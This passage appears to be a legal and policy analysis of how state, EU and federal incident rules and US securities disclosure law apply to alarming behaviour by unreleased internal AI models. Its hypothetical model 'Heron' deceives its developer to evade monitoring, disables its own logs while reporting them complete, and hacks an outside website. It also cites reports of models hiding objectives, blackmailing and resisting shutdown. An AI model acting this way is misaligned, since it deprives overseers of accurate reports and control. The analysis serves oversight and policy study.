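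California protects staff responsible for managing safety risks when they report a serious danger or a violation to the attorney general. Kwon and Casper note that New York's act has no equivalent protection. Neither state requires companies to attach test results or incident logs to their summaries, so officials cannot check the conclusions. By contrast, inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission work inside American nuclear plants and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

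Kwon and Casper argue that EU regulators will mostly see a company's general framework, because the detailed Model Reports are due only when a model goes on the market. But earlier in the same paper, they argue that most internal models count as placed on the market under Recital 97. If that is right, these models need Model Reports too, so a company can't safely rely on either argument without considering the other.

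Kwon and Casper set out several possible remedies without choosing among them. A law could apply to any model that does important work or has access to sensitive systems, whatever the company calls it. This targets the right models but depends on honest reporting. A law could instead require a company to report once it has used a set amount of computing power to run a model. This would be easier to check, but would cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. They also suggest that regulators could receive the underlying test data and that fines could rise with revenue.

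### What the federal bills would add

Of the pending bills, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Representative Moran introduced in the House in June, would probably do the most for early warning. LegiScan lists it as H.R. 9477 and shows no progress since its referral to the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The bill would apply to companies that train models above a threshold set by the Secretary of Commerce, whether or not they release them. Reportable events would include incidents, near misses in which only luck prevented an incident, and findings that a model could seriously help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction. A company would have seven days to report once it knew, or reasonably believed, that such an event had happened.

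The table applies the bill and the existing laws to four events involving Heron. The answers are interpretations of the definitions, not rulings. The EU answers assume that the AI Act covers Heron.

| Event | California | New York from 2027 | EU code | House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies Heron's weights. Nobody is hurt. | No incident report | No incident report | 5 days | 7 days |
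| During real work, Heron deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, showing a materially higher catastrophic risk. | 15 days | 72 hours | Only if serious harm follows | 7 days |
| In a test with accidental internet access, Heron hacks a stranger's website. | Probably no incident report | Probably no incident report | Perhaps, within 5 days | Probably, within 7 days |
| Heron's score on a hacking test jumps from 9% to 38%. | Next quarterly summary, if the company assesses the risk | Next quarterly summary, if the company assesses the risk | No incident report | 7 days, if the ability could seriously threaten national security or public safety |

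The third event resembles the incidents in which Anthropic's models hacked real websites. Anthropic disclosed those incidents itself, but the state laws probably wouldn't have required it to.

The bill's trigger for AI research automation covers a model that has shown, "when unprompted", that it can materially speed up or automate AI research. This is a serious flaw because staff normally tell a model what to work on. Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research by August, but a person set the goal in all of that work, so a company could argue that none of it was unprompted. Deleting "when unprompted" would fix this.

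Enforcement would be much stronger than in the states. The Secretary could inspect records, issue subpoenas and impose penalties of up to $2 million. Each day of a continuing violation would count separately, so a report 30 days late could cost a company up to $60 million. If a report showed an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, the Secretary would have to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours. The Secretary would also have to tell them within 30 days about any supplemental report, which a company files as it learns more.

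In return, no government could use a company's report to regulate the company or bring an enforcement action against it, except to enforce the reporting duty. Officials could still act on the information to prevent harm. The protection should make companies more willing to report, but an official who learned from a report that a developer was careless would need evidence from another source before punishing the developer.

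The FRONTIER Act is broader. The House text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Obernolte and Franklin introduced in July, would create a new Commerce Department official to receive incident reports and registrations. Its standard for acceptable risk applies to a frontier model "made available or used" in commerce, and "used" could include internal deployment. Trahan's office says in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) that the official would have 180 days to write rules defining substantial changes to a model. Those rules could close the second gap if they counted small changes together.

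The July bill used spending as well as revenue to decide which companies to cover, so it might include a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that companies would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and that three of the four kinds of incident would count even if they caused no harm. Trahan has since revised the bill, so some of these details may have changed.

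In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the revised version with two new bills from early December. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require the government's approval before a company could release an advanced model. This would do little about models a company plans to keep internal, and might encourage it to keep more of them internal. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Of these proposals, it addresses information asymmetry most directly, because officials would no longer depend on what a company chose to write down. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until mid-2028.

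In September, Senators Coons, Britt, Schatz and Lankford proposed a separate disclosure bill that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*. The commission usually protects consumers and competition. It could check whether a company's public claims were true, but it would need new technical staff to judge a report on a model that consumers don't use. The bill would help with unreleased models only if its duties began at training or internal use rather than at a product's release.

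### Whether federal law would replace the state reports

This looked likely in June, when Obernolte and Trahan circulated a draft bill. The draft would have overridden some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Your AI Reference reports that it covered laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI, and that Trahan's office expected the frontier safety statutes to be "federalized". The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, still promised uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

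By December, the politics had changed, and Hashim and colleagues found that none of the three main bills would override stronger state laws. In September, ARI (2026) and a coalition of other groups had urged the Senate to let states go beyond any federal standard. They also complained that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models. But a bill that preserves stronger state laws could still override weaker ones, so if Congress adopted a 72-hour deadline, California's 15-day deadline might be less secure than its quarterly summaries.

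The House incident bill has no clause overriding state reporting duties. It could still replace some state reports, because California and New York let their regulators accept compliance with a federal incident rule that is at least substantially equivalent to their own. California's Office of Emergency Services could plausibly accept a seven-day federal deadline in place of the state's 15-day one. New York would have trouble doing the same, because its own deadline is 72 hours.

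If California accepted the federal rule, companies could choose to report incidents only to the federal government. Unlike New York's act, SB 53 doesn't require them to send the state a copy. California should therefore accept a federal rule only if companies must also send the state copies of their reports. The quarterly summaries would continue in both states, because these provisions apply only to incident reports.

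### What regulators have done with the reports so far

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. On the standard schedule, each large developer should have sent California three summaries by early December. With roughly five frontier developers in the United States, the Office of Emergency Services should have about 15 summaries. The public can't check that number, because the summaries are confidential and SB 53 doesn't require the Office to publish how many it has received.

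The law requires an annual report on critical safety incidents, starting in January 2027. The report will contain only anonymised totals, and because the law defines these incidents narrowly, the total could be zero in a year when companies had many worrying incidents. New York's first annual report is due in 2028 and can be more useful, since the state's office may include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

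It is also unclear how much California could do about a disturbing summary. SB 53 gives the Office no power to stop a company from using a model. The law expressly allows the Office to send incident reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the quarterly summaries. New York's act allows its office to share both. California should add the summaries to its provision, because the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation is much better equipped than a state emergency agency to test a claim about a dangerous model.

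The clearest case of officials acting on news about unreleased models is still the 2026 cryptography warning, when the NSA pressed network operators to change their encryption. The news apparently came from private talks with the AI companies, not from a report that any of these laws required.

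## Working out what US securities law already requires

Investors have no equivalent of California's quarterly summaries. When an unreleased model does something alarming, a listed developer has to work out from general securities rules whether to tell investors. Jia's *The LLM Public Offering* argues that these rules already compel much of what AI companies should disclose, even though they do not specifically address modern AI risks. That is plausible for losses, contracts and lawsuits, but much less clear for a dangerous ability in an unreleased model.

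A securities lawyer would ask four questions about a fact the company might have to disclose. Does any form or rule require the company to disclose it? Is it material? Would leaving it out make something the company has already said misleading? What liability follows if the company gets this wrong?

Suppose Heron's developer is publicly traded and worth $500 billion. Heron is still unreleased, and the company has just recorded the model's jump in hacking ability. In October, during real work, Heron switched off the logging on one of its tasks and reported that the logs were complete. Engineers found out two days later and fixed the problem, and nobody was hurt.

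### Whether any form calls for the fact

US securities law doesn't impose a general duty on companies to disclose every material fact. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024), the Supreme Court repeated a line from *Basic v. Levinson*: "Silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading". A company can keep important news to itself for weeks if no rule requires disclosure and omitting the news doesn't make anything it has said misleading. Stock exchanges expect listed companies to publish important news promptly, but shareholders generally can't sue to enforce that.

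Regulation S-K, a list of numbered items, sets most of the contents of the S-1 and the annual 10-K. The table applies the relevant items to Heron.

| Rule | What the company must disclose | Does it cover Heron? |
|---|---|---|
| Item 101, the business | Products, development of new ones, competition and the effects of regulation, where material | Only if Heron is a planned product or the business depends on it |
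| Item 103, legal proceedings | Material lawsuits, including cases the company knows a government is contemplating | Not until someone sues or an agency prepares a case |
| Item 105, risk factors | Material factors that make the investment speculative or risky | Probably, as a risk |
| Item 106, cybersecurity | Each year, how the company manages cybersecurity risks, and any material effects of them | Perhaps, because of the disabled logs |
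| Item 303, management's discussion | Known trends and uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material financial effect | Only if such an effect is reasonably likely, or nobody can judge how likely it is |
| 8-K, Item 1.05 | A material cybersecurity incident | Perhaps, if the incident is material |
| 8-K, Item 8.01 | Anything else the company considers important | Optional |
| S-1 | Items 101, 103, 105 and 303, plus any material fact needed to keep the rest from misleading | As above, when the company offers shares |

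Item 105 comes closest to covering a model's dangerous ability. As reproduced in FindLaw's *Risk factors*, it requires companies to explain concisely how each risk affects them. It discourages them from listing risks that could apply to any company, and requires any they do list to go at the end of the section. Nearly every company now uses AI, so a warning that "AI systems can make mistakes" belongs at the end, but a developer's warning that it relies on a model able to get around its monitoring should appear much nearer the front.

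Before 2020, Item 105 covered only the "most significant" risk factors, as a chart by the law firm Jones Day (2020) shows. The SEC changed this to "material" factors, hoping for disclosures better tailored to each company, according to the National Law Review. Companies must also report material changes to their risk factors in the quarterly 10-Q, as Lexis Practice Advisor explains, so Heron's owner may not be able to wait for the next annual report.

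Item 303 may require companies to disclose some risks of internal AI models, because it covers "uncertainties" as well as trends. The uncertainty has to be known to the company and bear on such things as sales, income or cash, according to the text reproduced in Deloitte's *Subpart 229.300*.

The SEC's *Management's Discussion and Analysis, Selected Financial Data, and Supplementary Financial Information* (2021), the release that last revised the item, narrows it further. Companies needn't disclose events that have only a remote chance of happening. One commenter asked the SEC to weigh an event's probability against its size. The SEC refused, partly because this could lead companies to disclose large but improbable events, which include most catastrophic AI risks.

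An exception that may matter more for AI than for any other industry applies when management cannot assess how likely an event is. Management then can't dismiss the event as remote, and should disclose the uncertainty if the event would probably have a material effect and leaving it out would significantly change the picture investors have. So a company that admits it has no idea how likely an event is might have to disclose it under Item 303, even where a company that could defend an estimate of 2% might reasonably stay silent. Frontier developers often can't make such an estimate, as Anthropic's doubts about its own tests of Model 2 suggest.

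The SEC's cybersecurity rules are the other rules that might require disclosure. They require an annual account of how the company manages cybersecurity risks and prompt notice of material incidents on an 8-K (Gerding, 2024, *The State of Disclosure Review*). The rules define an incident as an unauthorised occurrence, on or through the company's own systems, that jeopardises those systems or the information in them. The definition doesn't require a human attacker. Heron's tampering with the logs fits it fairly well, though the SEC wrote the rule with hackers in mind and no court seems to have applied it to a company's own model. The definition would fit badly if Heron hacked a stranger's website, because the danger would be to somebody else's systems.

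Theft of Heron's weights fits best. A listed developer that considered the theft material would have to disclose it publicly within four business days, even if nobody was hurt and the state incident rules didn't apply. The company can delay if the US attorney general finds that disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety. Gerding adds that a company may consult the FBI and other agencies before deciding whether an incident is material.

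The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material, not when it happens. The company must decide without unreasonable delay, which is a better safeguard than Anthropic's policy has for its 30-day limit. But a long internal argument about what Heron was doing could still delay that decision.

### Whether the fact is material

The Supreme Court set the basic test for materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about a document asking shareholders to approve the sale of their company. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. The Court also described such a fact as one that would have significantly altered the "total mix" of information available. It rejected a looser test, which covered anything a shareholder *might* consider important, because it thought companies would protect themselves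 by burying shareholders in trivia.

*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) dealt with events that may never happen. Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, then agreed to a merger. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. The Court held that the importance of an uncertain event depends on its probability weighed against its magnitude, in light of everything the company does.

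Applying this mechanically to Heron gives a small number. Suppose there is a 2% chance that Heron causes a disaster costing the company $50 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion, or 0.2% of the company's value. Shares in large companies often move by more than that on a day with no news.

A lawyer who advised silence based on expected loss alone would be taking a serious risk. *Basic* requires a judgement about probability and size, and multiplying them loses information. A certain loss of $1 billion has the same expected value as a 2% chance of losing $50 billion, but the larger loss could wipe out a tenth of the company's value, and many investors would want to know about that risk for that reason alone.

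The 2% estimate is also uncertain. If the company's experts put the chance between 0.1% and 10%, the expected loss ranges from $50 million to $5 billion. The upper figure is 1% of the company's value.

Investors may care more about the incident's other consequences than about the disaster. Suppose the October incident makes the company postpone Heron's launch by three months, and investors had expected Heron to earn $3 billion in profit in that time. That loss is nearly certain and three times the expected loss from the disaster. The incident could also put a government contract at risk, or make investors doubt everything the company has told them about its safeguards. I expect most real disputes over materiality to be about consequences like these.

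The Supreme Court has resisted fixed cut-offs for materiality in harder cases too. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a drug maker argued that a handful of reports that its cold remedy destroyed people's sense of smell were immaterial because there were too few to be statistically significant. The Court disagreed because doctors, regulators and investors act on weaker evidence. An AI developer with two or three alarming incidents would have trouble arguing that they were too few to be material.

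There is no numerical threshold for materiality in general, though the SEC can set one for a specific kind of disclosure. Item 103 sets a threshold of $300,000 for environmental cases brought by a government. According to Jones Day's chart, a company may instead choose its own threshold, up to $1 million or 1% of its current assets, whichever is lower.

Good news can be material too. Heron's jump in hacking ability might make it a very valuable security product. A company can't decide that an opportunity offsets a danger and conclude that there is nothing to report, because an investor could consider both important.

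The biggest limitation of securities law as a safety warning is that it focuses on losses to the company's shareholders. Suppose a company whose shares are worth $500 billion has a 2% chance of causing a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage to the public, and courts would make the company pay $50 billion of that. The expected harm to the public is $20 billion, but the expected loss to the company is $1 billion. Shareholders can't lose more than the value of their shares, however bad the disaster, so the materiality test discounts the most extreme risks most heavily. Large index funds would also suffer from the wider damage, but courts generally consider only what matters to someone as an investor in this company.

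### Whether silence would make an earlier statement misleading

Even when no form requires a company to disclose a fact, the company may have to disclose it because of something else it has said. Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, prohibits false statements of material fact. It also prohibits omitting a material fact that investors need to avoid being misled by what the company has said.

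*Macquarie* settled how far that second part goes. A Macquarie subsidiary stored fuel oil, including a type with about 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5% sulphur limit for shipping fuel, effective from 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the limit in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for the high-sulphur oil was shrinking, and its shares fell 41%. An investor sued under Rule 10b-5, arguing that Item 303 had required Macquarie to disclose the threat.

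The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that private investors cannot sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over pure omissions, where the company has said nothing on the subject, even if the omission violates Item 303. They can sue over half-truths, which "state the truth only so far as it goes". The SEC can still enforce Item 303.

A company that never mentions oversight of its internal models is safer from private suits under Rule 10b-5 than one that describes its oversight and leaves something out, which gives developers an incentive to stay silent. But a frontier developer can hardly write a risk factor section without mentioning that its models might misbehave. Once it does, two decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, become important.

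The first concerned Google+, a social network. In March 2018, Google discovered a software flaw that had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of users since 2015. An internal memo warned that disclosure would attract regulators and comparisons with Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal. Google fixed the flaw without disclosing it. Its parent, Alphabet, had warned investors about the risk of such problems in its annual report, and its next two quarterly reports stated that the risk factors had not materially changed. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the flaw that October. In 2021 the court let the shareholders' lawsuit proceed, reasoning that warning investors something might happen can mislead them if it already has, and that fixing the flaw didn't make the omission harmless. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024.

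The Ninth Circuit went further in a case against Facebook. The company's annual report for 2016 warned that outsiders could improperly obtain or use people's data, though it already knew that Cambridge Analytica had done so. Facebook argued that the warning was about harm to its business, which hadn't yet happened. In 2023 the court held that the misuse itself was enough to make the warning misleading, so shareholders didn't have to show harm to the business. The Supreme Court heard argument in November 2024 but dismissed the case without ruling on it, so the decision stands in the Ninth Circuit.

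Other courts may be more sympathetic to companies. In an unpublished 2015 decision about the restaurant company Yum! Brands, the Sixth Circuit treated risk factors as warnings about the future, not statements about the present. That argument is somewhat persuasive, since readers wouldn't normally take "our factories could catch fire" to mean that none ever has. Some lawyers now recommend an opening sentence saying that the risk factors should not be read as indicating whether an event has already occurred. But the more specific a warning is, the harder it is to read it as being only about the future. Someone who reads that a model "could" evade oversight will reasonably assume that the company would have disclosed it if a model had already done so.

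The table shows how the October incident might affect six possible passages in the next filing by Heron's developer if the incident is material and a court follows the Ninth Circuit.

| Passage in the filing | Probable result |
|---|---|
| Nothing about oversight of models | A pure omission, so no private claim for a half-truth under Rule 10b-5 |
| "Our models could evade our oversight." | Probably misleading, because one already has |
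| "An internal model has evaded our monitoring, and others could." | Probably safe, unless the company plays down what happened |
| "We believe our monitoring is effective." | An opinion, but misleading if the company omits facts that seriously undercut it |
| "A person reviews every change to our training code." | False, because 6% of changes go in without review |
| "Safety is at the heart of our work." | Usually too vague to support a claim |

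In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can still mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. If Heron's developer told investors it believed its monitoring was effective, but didn't mention a recent test in which the monitor missed one in eight sabotage attempts, a court might find the statement misleading.

A company that published the second passage in February, before the October incident, told the truth at the time. But if its first 10-Q after October states that its risk factors haven't materially changed, the company has done almost exactly what Alphabet did.

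If the developer of a public model has published a system card describing how the model evaded monitoring, that information is already part of the total mix, and a vague sentence in a filing is less likely to mislead anyone. This defence doesn't work for Heron, because an unreleased model usually has no system card and investors have only the filing.

### What liability follows

Investors can sue under two main provisions. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers registration statements, including the S-1. Rule 10b-5 covers almost anything a company says that could affect a purchase or sale of its securities, including private sales, so it applied to developers before they listed.

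| | Section 11 | Rule 10b-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Buyers who can trace their shares to the registration statement | People who bought or sold after the misleading statement |
| Can a pure omission be enough? | Yes, if a rule required the company to include the fact | No |
| What must investors show about intent? | Nothing, in a claim against the company | That the defendant acted deliberately or recklessly |
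| Main defence | Directors and underwriters can show that they took reasonable care; the company itself can't use this defence | The defendant made an honest mistake |
| Damages | Measured from the offering price; the defendants can subtract losses that had other causes | The loss that investors prove the deception caused |

Suppose Heron's developer sells 100 million new shares at $100 each, and the price falls to $85 after the October incident becomes public. If all the buyers still hold their shares and can trace them to the offering, Section 11 damages could reach $1.5 billion. If the company proves that $10 of the fall came from a general drop in AI stocks, damages drop to $500 million. The buyers wouldn't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them.

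*Macquarie* does not change Section 11, and the Supreme Court noted that Section 11's wording does create liability for a failure to speak. An omission under Item 303 may therefore cost a company far more in an S-1 than in a 10-K. Benjamin writes in *Stuck with Steckman* that the Ninth Circuit held decades ago, in *Steckman v. Hart Brewing*, that violating Item 303 automatically supports a Section 11 claim.

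*Stuck with Steckman* argues that the court was wrong, because Item 303's "reasonably likely" standard is lower than *Basic*'s "substantial likelihood" and a fact could meet the first without being material under the second. The reverse can also happen with catastrophic AI risks. A 2% chance of a $50 billion loss might be too remote for Item 303 but still material under *Basic*. Investors would then have no claim based on Item 303 and would have to rely on Item 105 or find a half-truth in the company's statements.

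A model that evades oversight well leaves its developer unaware that anything has happened. Item 303 covers only what management knows, and under Rule 10b-5 a company that honestly didn't know has a good defence. But under Section 11, a company could be liable for stating that no model had ever evaded its monitoring, even if it had every reason to believe this. A developer therefore has good reason to write "we have not detected any evasion" instead of "there has been no evasion". Where the complaint is about a missing fact, some courts require that the company could have known it.

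The law protects predictions more than statements of fact. Under a 1995 law, private investors generally can't win a suit over a forward-looking statement if the company labelled it as one and added meaningful warnings about what could prove it wrong. They also lose if they can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. So a listed company that writes "we expect our safeguards to keep pace with Heron's abilities" in its 10-K, with specific warnings, is fairly safe. Statements about the past or present, such as "Heron has never disabled its logs", don't get this protection, even with warnings.

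Congress excluded initial public offerings from this safe harbour and limited it to companies that already file reports with the SEC. A company going public has no record of past forecasts for investors to check, and its owners are selling shares to people who know much less than they do. Predictions in a first S-1 therefore depend on weaker protections. SEC Rule 175 protects forecasts that a company makes in good faith and on a reasonable basis. Judges also apply a doctrine called "bespeaks caution", under which specific warnings can stop a prediction from being misleading.

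Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) reports that lawyers list every hazard they can think of, partly to get these protections. A frontier developer that did this could produce forty pages of warnings in which the one that matters is hard to find.

### How the SEC has approached AI disclosure

Gerding, who then led the SEC's corporate finance division, wrote in June 2024 that existing rules may require companies to disclose how they use AI and what risks it brings. His staff would check whether companies defined what they meant by AI, tailored their account of material risks, focused on their actual or planned uses, and had a reasonable basis for their claims about AI's prospects. The statement had no legal force and created no new duties.

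Most of that list is meant to prevent hype. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) mentions one early case, which also involved hype. Two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 in 2024 to settle charges that they had made false or misleading claims about their own use of AI. A developer that conceals what Heron can do is instead understating its AI's capabilities.

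Gerding's staff also couldn't ask about unreleased models they had never heard of, although they could tell a company during a review that its risk factors were vague. The division must review every listed company at least once every three years, and it reviewed about 3,300 in the 2023 fiscal year.

The head of enforcement, David Woodcock, took a firmer line in October 2026. "Our principal concern is that people are making accurate disclosures about material information", he told Reuters (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). Where companies fail to do this, he added, "enforcement will be present". He spoke as investors worried about an AI bubble and circular deals, and EconoTimes notes that Reuters named no company or filing under examination. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that his staff are also looking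 for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly. That could include internal deployment, but none of Woodcock's reported remarks mention dangerous abilities.

The agency is also bringing fewer cases. It filed 348 enforcement actions in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, down from 456 the year before and 583 the year before that, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The law firm warns clients not to take comfort from the decline, because Woodcock wants a more active division and a new Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics should help it spot anomalies sooner. The division's priorities include fraud, which would cover a developer that lied about an incident, but it is harder to prove that a developer should have disclosed one unprompted.

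The SEC is moving towards requiring less disclosure. Georgiev (2026), a law professor, objected in July to a proposal that would let about 81% of the domestic companies in its analysis leave risk factors out of their periodic reports. In *SEC Rulemaking Updates Capital Markets Edition* (2026), WilmerHale expects the proposal to reduce the burden on newly public companies as well as smaller ones, so it may matter to a developer that has recently gone public.

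Private investors may be more likely to enforce the law. Pao and colleagues report that they filed 16 AI-related securities class actions in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2023. But such suits usually follow a fall in the share price, so they come after the bad news is public.

### When the developer is one division of a larger company

When a developer belongs to a larger company, as Google DeepMind and xAI do, the parent files, and the comparison is with the whole group. Item 303 treats a company and its subsidiaries as one, but management must also discuss a part of the business separately where investors need that to understand the business.

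If Heron belonged to a parent company worth $4 trillion, the $50 billion disaster would fall from 10% of the company's value to 1.25%, and the expected loss from 0.2% to 0.025%. Heron would be just as dangerous, but the argument for not disclosing the risk would be much stronger. Two developers with identical models could reach different answers about disclosure because one is part of a larger company with other businesses, such as advertising.

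A parent company's size isn't a complete defence, though. Google+ was a minor product at one of the world's largest companies, and the Ninth Circuit still thought investors could plausibly have cared about the flaw, because users' trust mattered to the whole business. Macquarie's trouble also began in a single subsidiary. A parent that has told investors its future depends on AI will struggle to argue that a serious failure in its AI division is immaterial.

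A subsidiary's public statements can expose its parent company to securities claims. In October 2023, a driverless car from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise struck a pedestrian and dragged her about 20 feet. According to Pao and colleagues, Cruise publicly suggested that the car had stopped on impact, although it was required to tell federal and state regulators what had really happened. The full story came out after California suspended Cruise's permit. Investors sued both companies, and in March 2025 a federal court in Michigan allowed key claims to proceed. The court compared the public statements with the regulatory record and found the gaps large enough to support allegations of both falsity and intent.

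The same court ruled that "fully driverless" was not actionable, because investors would have understood it to mean only that no safety driver was on board. The court could test the claim of "Level 4 autonomy", however, because an industry standard gives the term a technical definition. AI companies also use terms with published definitions. If a parent company's annual report states that no internal model has crossed a capability threshold in the developer's published safety policy, a court could check that statement against the policy.

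Two more things change for a parent company. First, a large established company seldom sells new shares, so Section 11 matters mainly when it registers bonds, for instance to pay for data centres. Second, information has to pass through more people. The engineers who found Heron's missing logs may work several layers below the lawyers who draft the 10-Q. SEC rules require listed companies to have procedures that bring important information to the people who prepare their reports, but those people have to recognise that a disabled log might matter to an investor.

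## What companies have told investors about AI risk so far

Many more companies warn investors about AI than a few years ago, but the warnings are mostly about lawsuits, competitors and hackers. Few describe what a company's own models might be able to do. The evidence for this comes mainly from three studies published in 2025. Anthropic's prospectus, the main part of its S-1, came out in October 2026 and went much further than these earlier warnings.

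### Annual reports and prompt notices

Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, analysed over 30,000 annual 10-K reports from more than 7,000 companies, covering 2020 to 2024. Their software searched for terms such as "machine learning", "chatbot" and "deepfake", and found about 110,000 matches in 50,700 different sentences. The researchers read a random sample of 385 matches and found only two that weren't about AI.

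The share of companies that mentioned AI in their risk factors rose from 4% in 2020 to 43% in 2024, and nearly all of that growth came after 2022. The passages were short, averaging 2.7 sentences per company in 2024. About a quarter of companies mentioned AI as a risk but not in the description of their business, so many of them were probably worried about other people's AI.

Two researchers labelled 444 sentences from the warnings of 50 companies, including the ten largest US technology companies. Those ten, which include Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, wrote an average of 17 sentences each on legal risks, 11 on competition and 8 on harms to society. They tended to attribute harms to society to other people's misuse of AI. Meta, for example, warned that it "may not have insight into, or control over" what third parties do with the technology. None of the 50 companies disclosed anything about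 dangerous AI capabilities.

That last result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only a few of the 50 companies build frontier models and the reports covered 2024, long before a model like Claude Mythos Preview existed. The search could also have missed relevant sentences. It did not include the term "language model", so it would have missed a warning about "our language models" that contained none of the other search terms.

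Nobody knows how many of the warnings were generic. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues say generic warnings were common in every group of companies they studied, but they had no systematic way to count them. SEC staff seem to have found them common too. The Social Science Research Council's *Quality over Quantity* (2025) reports that staff letters to companies consistently asked for more specifics about AI.

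That article also covers 8-Ks, which would be more likely than annual reports to include news of a serious incident. The council's AI Disclosures Project collected 7,856 AI-related 8-Ks that 1,741 companies had filed between November 1, 2022 and September 18, 2025. Almost all were about business matters such as licensing deals, computing contracts and financial results. Safety rarely came up, but the project had only sorted the filings by topic and had not yet analysed their full text, so it could have missed an incident described deep inside a filing.

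The project also found that Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet each filed between 9 and 14 AI-related 8-Ks. That is two or three times the average of about 4.5 across all 1,741 companies. The project describes these counts as low, and together they make up less than 1% of the total, but the five are an even smaller share of the companies. A company that mentioned AI every time it announced quarterly results would have filed about eleven of them in that period, so these counts could reflect little more than routine financial news.

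*Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025), by the non-profit Partnership on AI, reviewed financial reports, sustainability reports and official AI policies from 25 large technology companies and 25 large companies in other industries. It recorded whether each company covered a topic at all, a generous test. Forty of the 50 covered the risk of cybersecurity breaches, data loss and system failures. Only three, all technology companies, covered AI's effects on national or global security.

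The review's most important finding for internal models is that some companies mentioned their system cards in formal reports but left out the test results, so investors had to look elsewhere for them. Almost everything the companies wrote about AI's effects on people and society was also qualitative.

### What Anthropic's prospectus warns about

Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26, 2026. Its risk factors run to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's 2012 filing, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Quantinuum, a quantum computing company, had the second-longest risk factors in that comparison, at 50,400 words, so length alone doesn't show that a company is worried about catastrophe.

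Much of the risk factors section in Anthropic's IPO prospectus is about ordinary business problems, including keeping staff and dealing with regulators, and about the company's dispute with the Pentagon. *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet 虎嗅, counts nine safety risk factors, six of them about AI itself. They cover weapons, cyberattacks, models acting on their own and recursive self-improvement.

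These passages are unusually strongly worded. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes a warning that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", a concern the company acknowledges exists "within our organization". The company also warns in the prospectus that increasingly autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes a report by The Register that also mentions warnings that models could blackmail people or resist being shut down.

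Anthropic gave investors a separate warning about internal deployment. It said that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. It warned that a misaligned internal model could undermine that research, introduce vulnerabilities into the company's systems or into the training of later models, or operate outside the company's controls. Anthropic also wrote that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, in part by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

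This risk factor is much better than the generic ones in the 10-K study because it describes a problem few other companies could have and explains how the damage would happen. But the passages Nolan quotes give no probabilities. They also omit how often a model has already done any of these things, which an investor would need to know to judge whether the danger is remote.

### How one warning changed in fifteen days

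The most informative disclosure came in revisions to the S-1. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compared three versions of a risk factor about AI research automation. The risk factor refers to a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, which is met when AI progress reaches double the baseline rate and automation is a plausible cause.

| Version | Would Anthropic notice faster progress? | Has it met the threshold? |
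|---|---|---|
| October 26 | It "may not identify" a significant acceleration until afterwards | No warning that it was close |
| November 2 | It had "in the past not identified" one until afterwards | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, but no current model had |
| November 10 | Same as November 2 | Yes, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

The November 2 change stated as fact what the earlier text had described as a possibility. The courts' reasoning in the Google+ and Facebook cases gives companies a strong reason to make such corrections. Letters from SEC staff may soon show whether Anthropic made this one unprompted. The staff usually send a company comments on its draft prospectus, and they publish those letters no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, which here means mid-December at the earliest.

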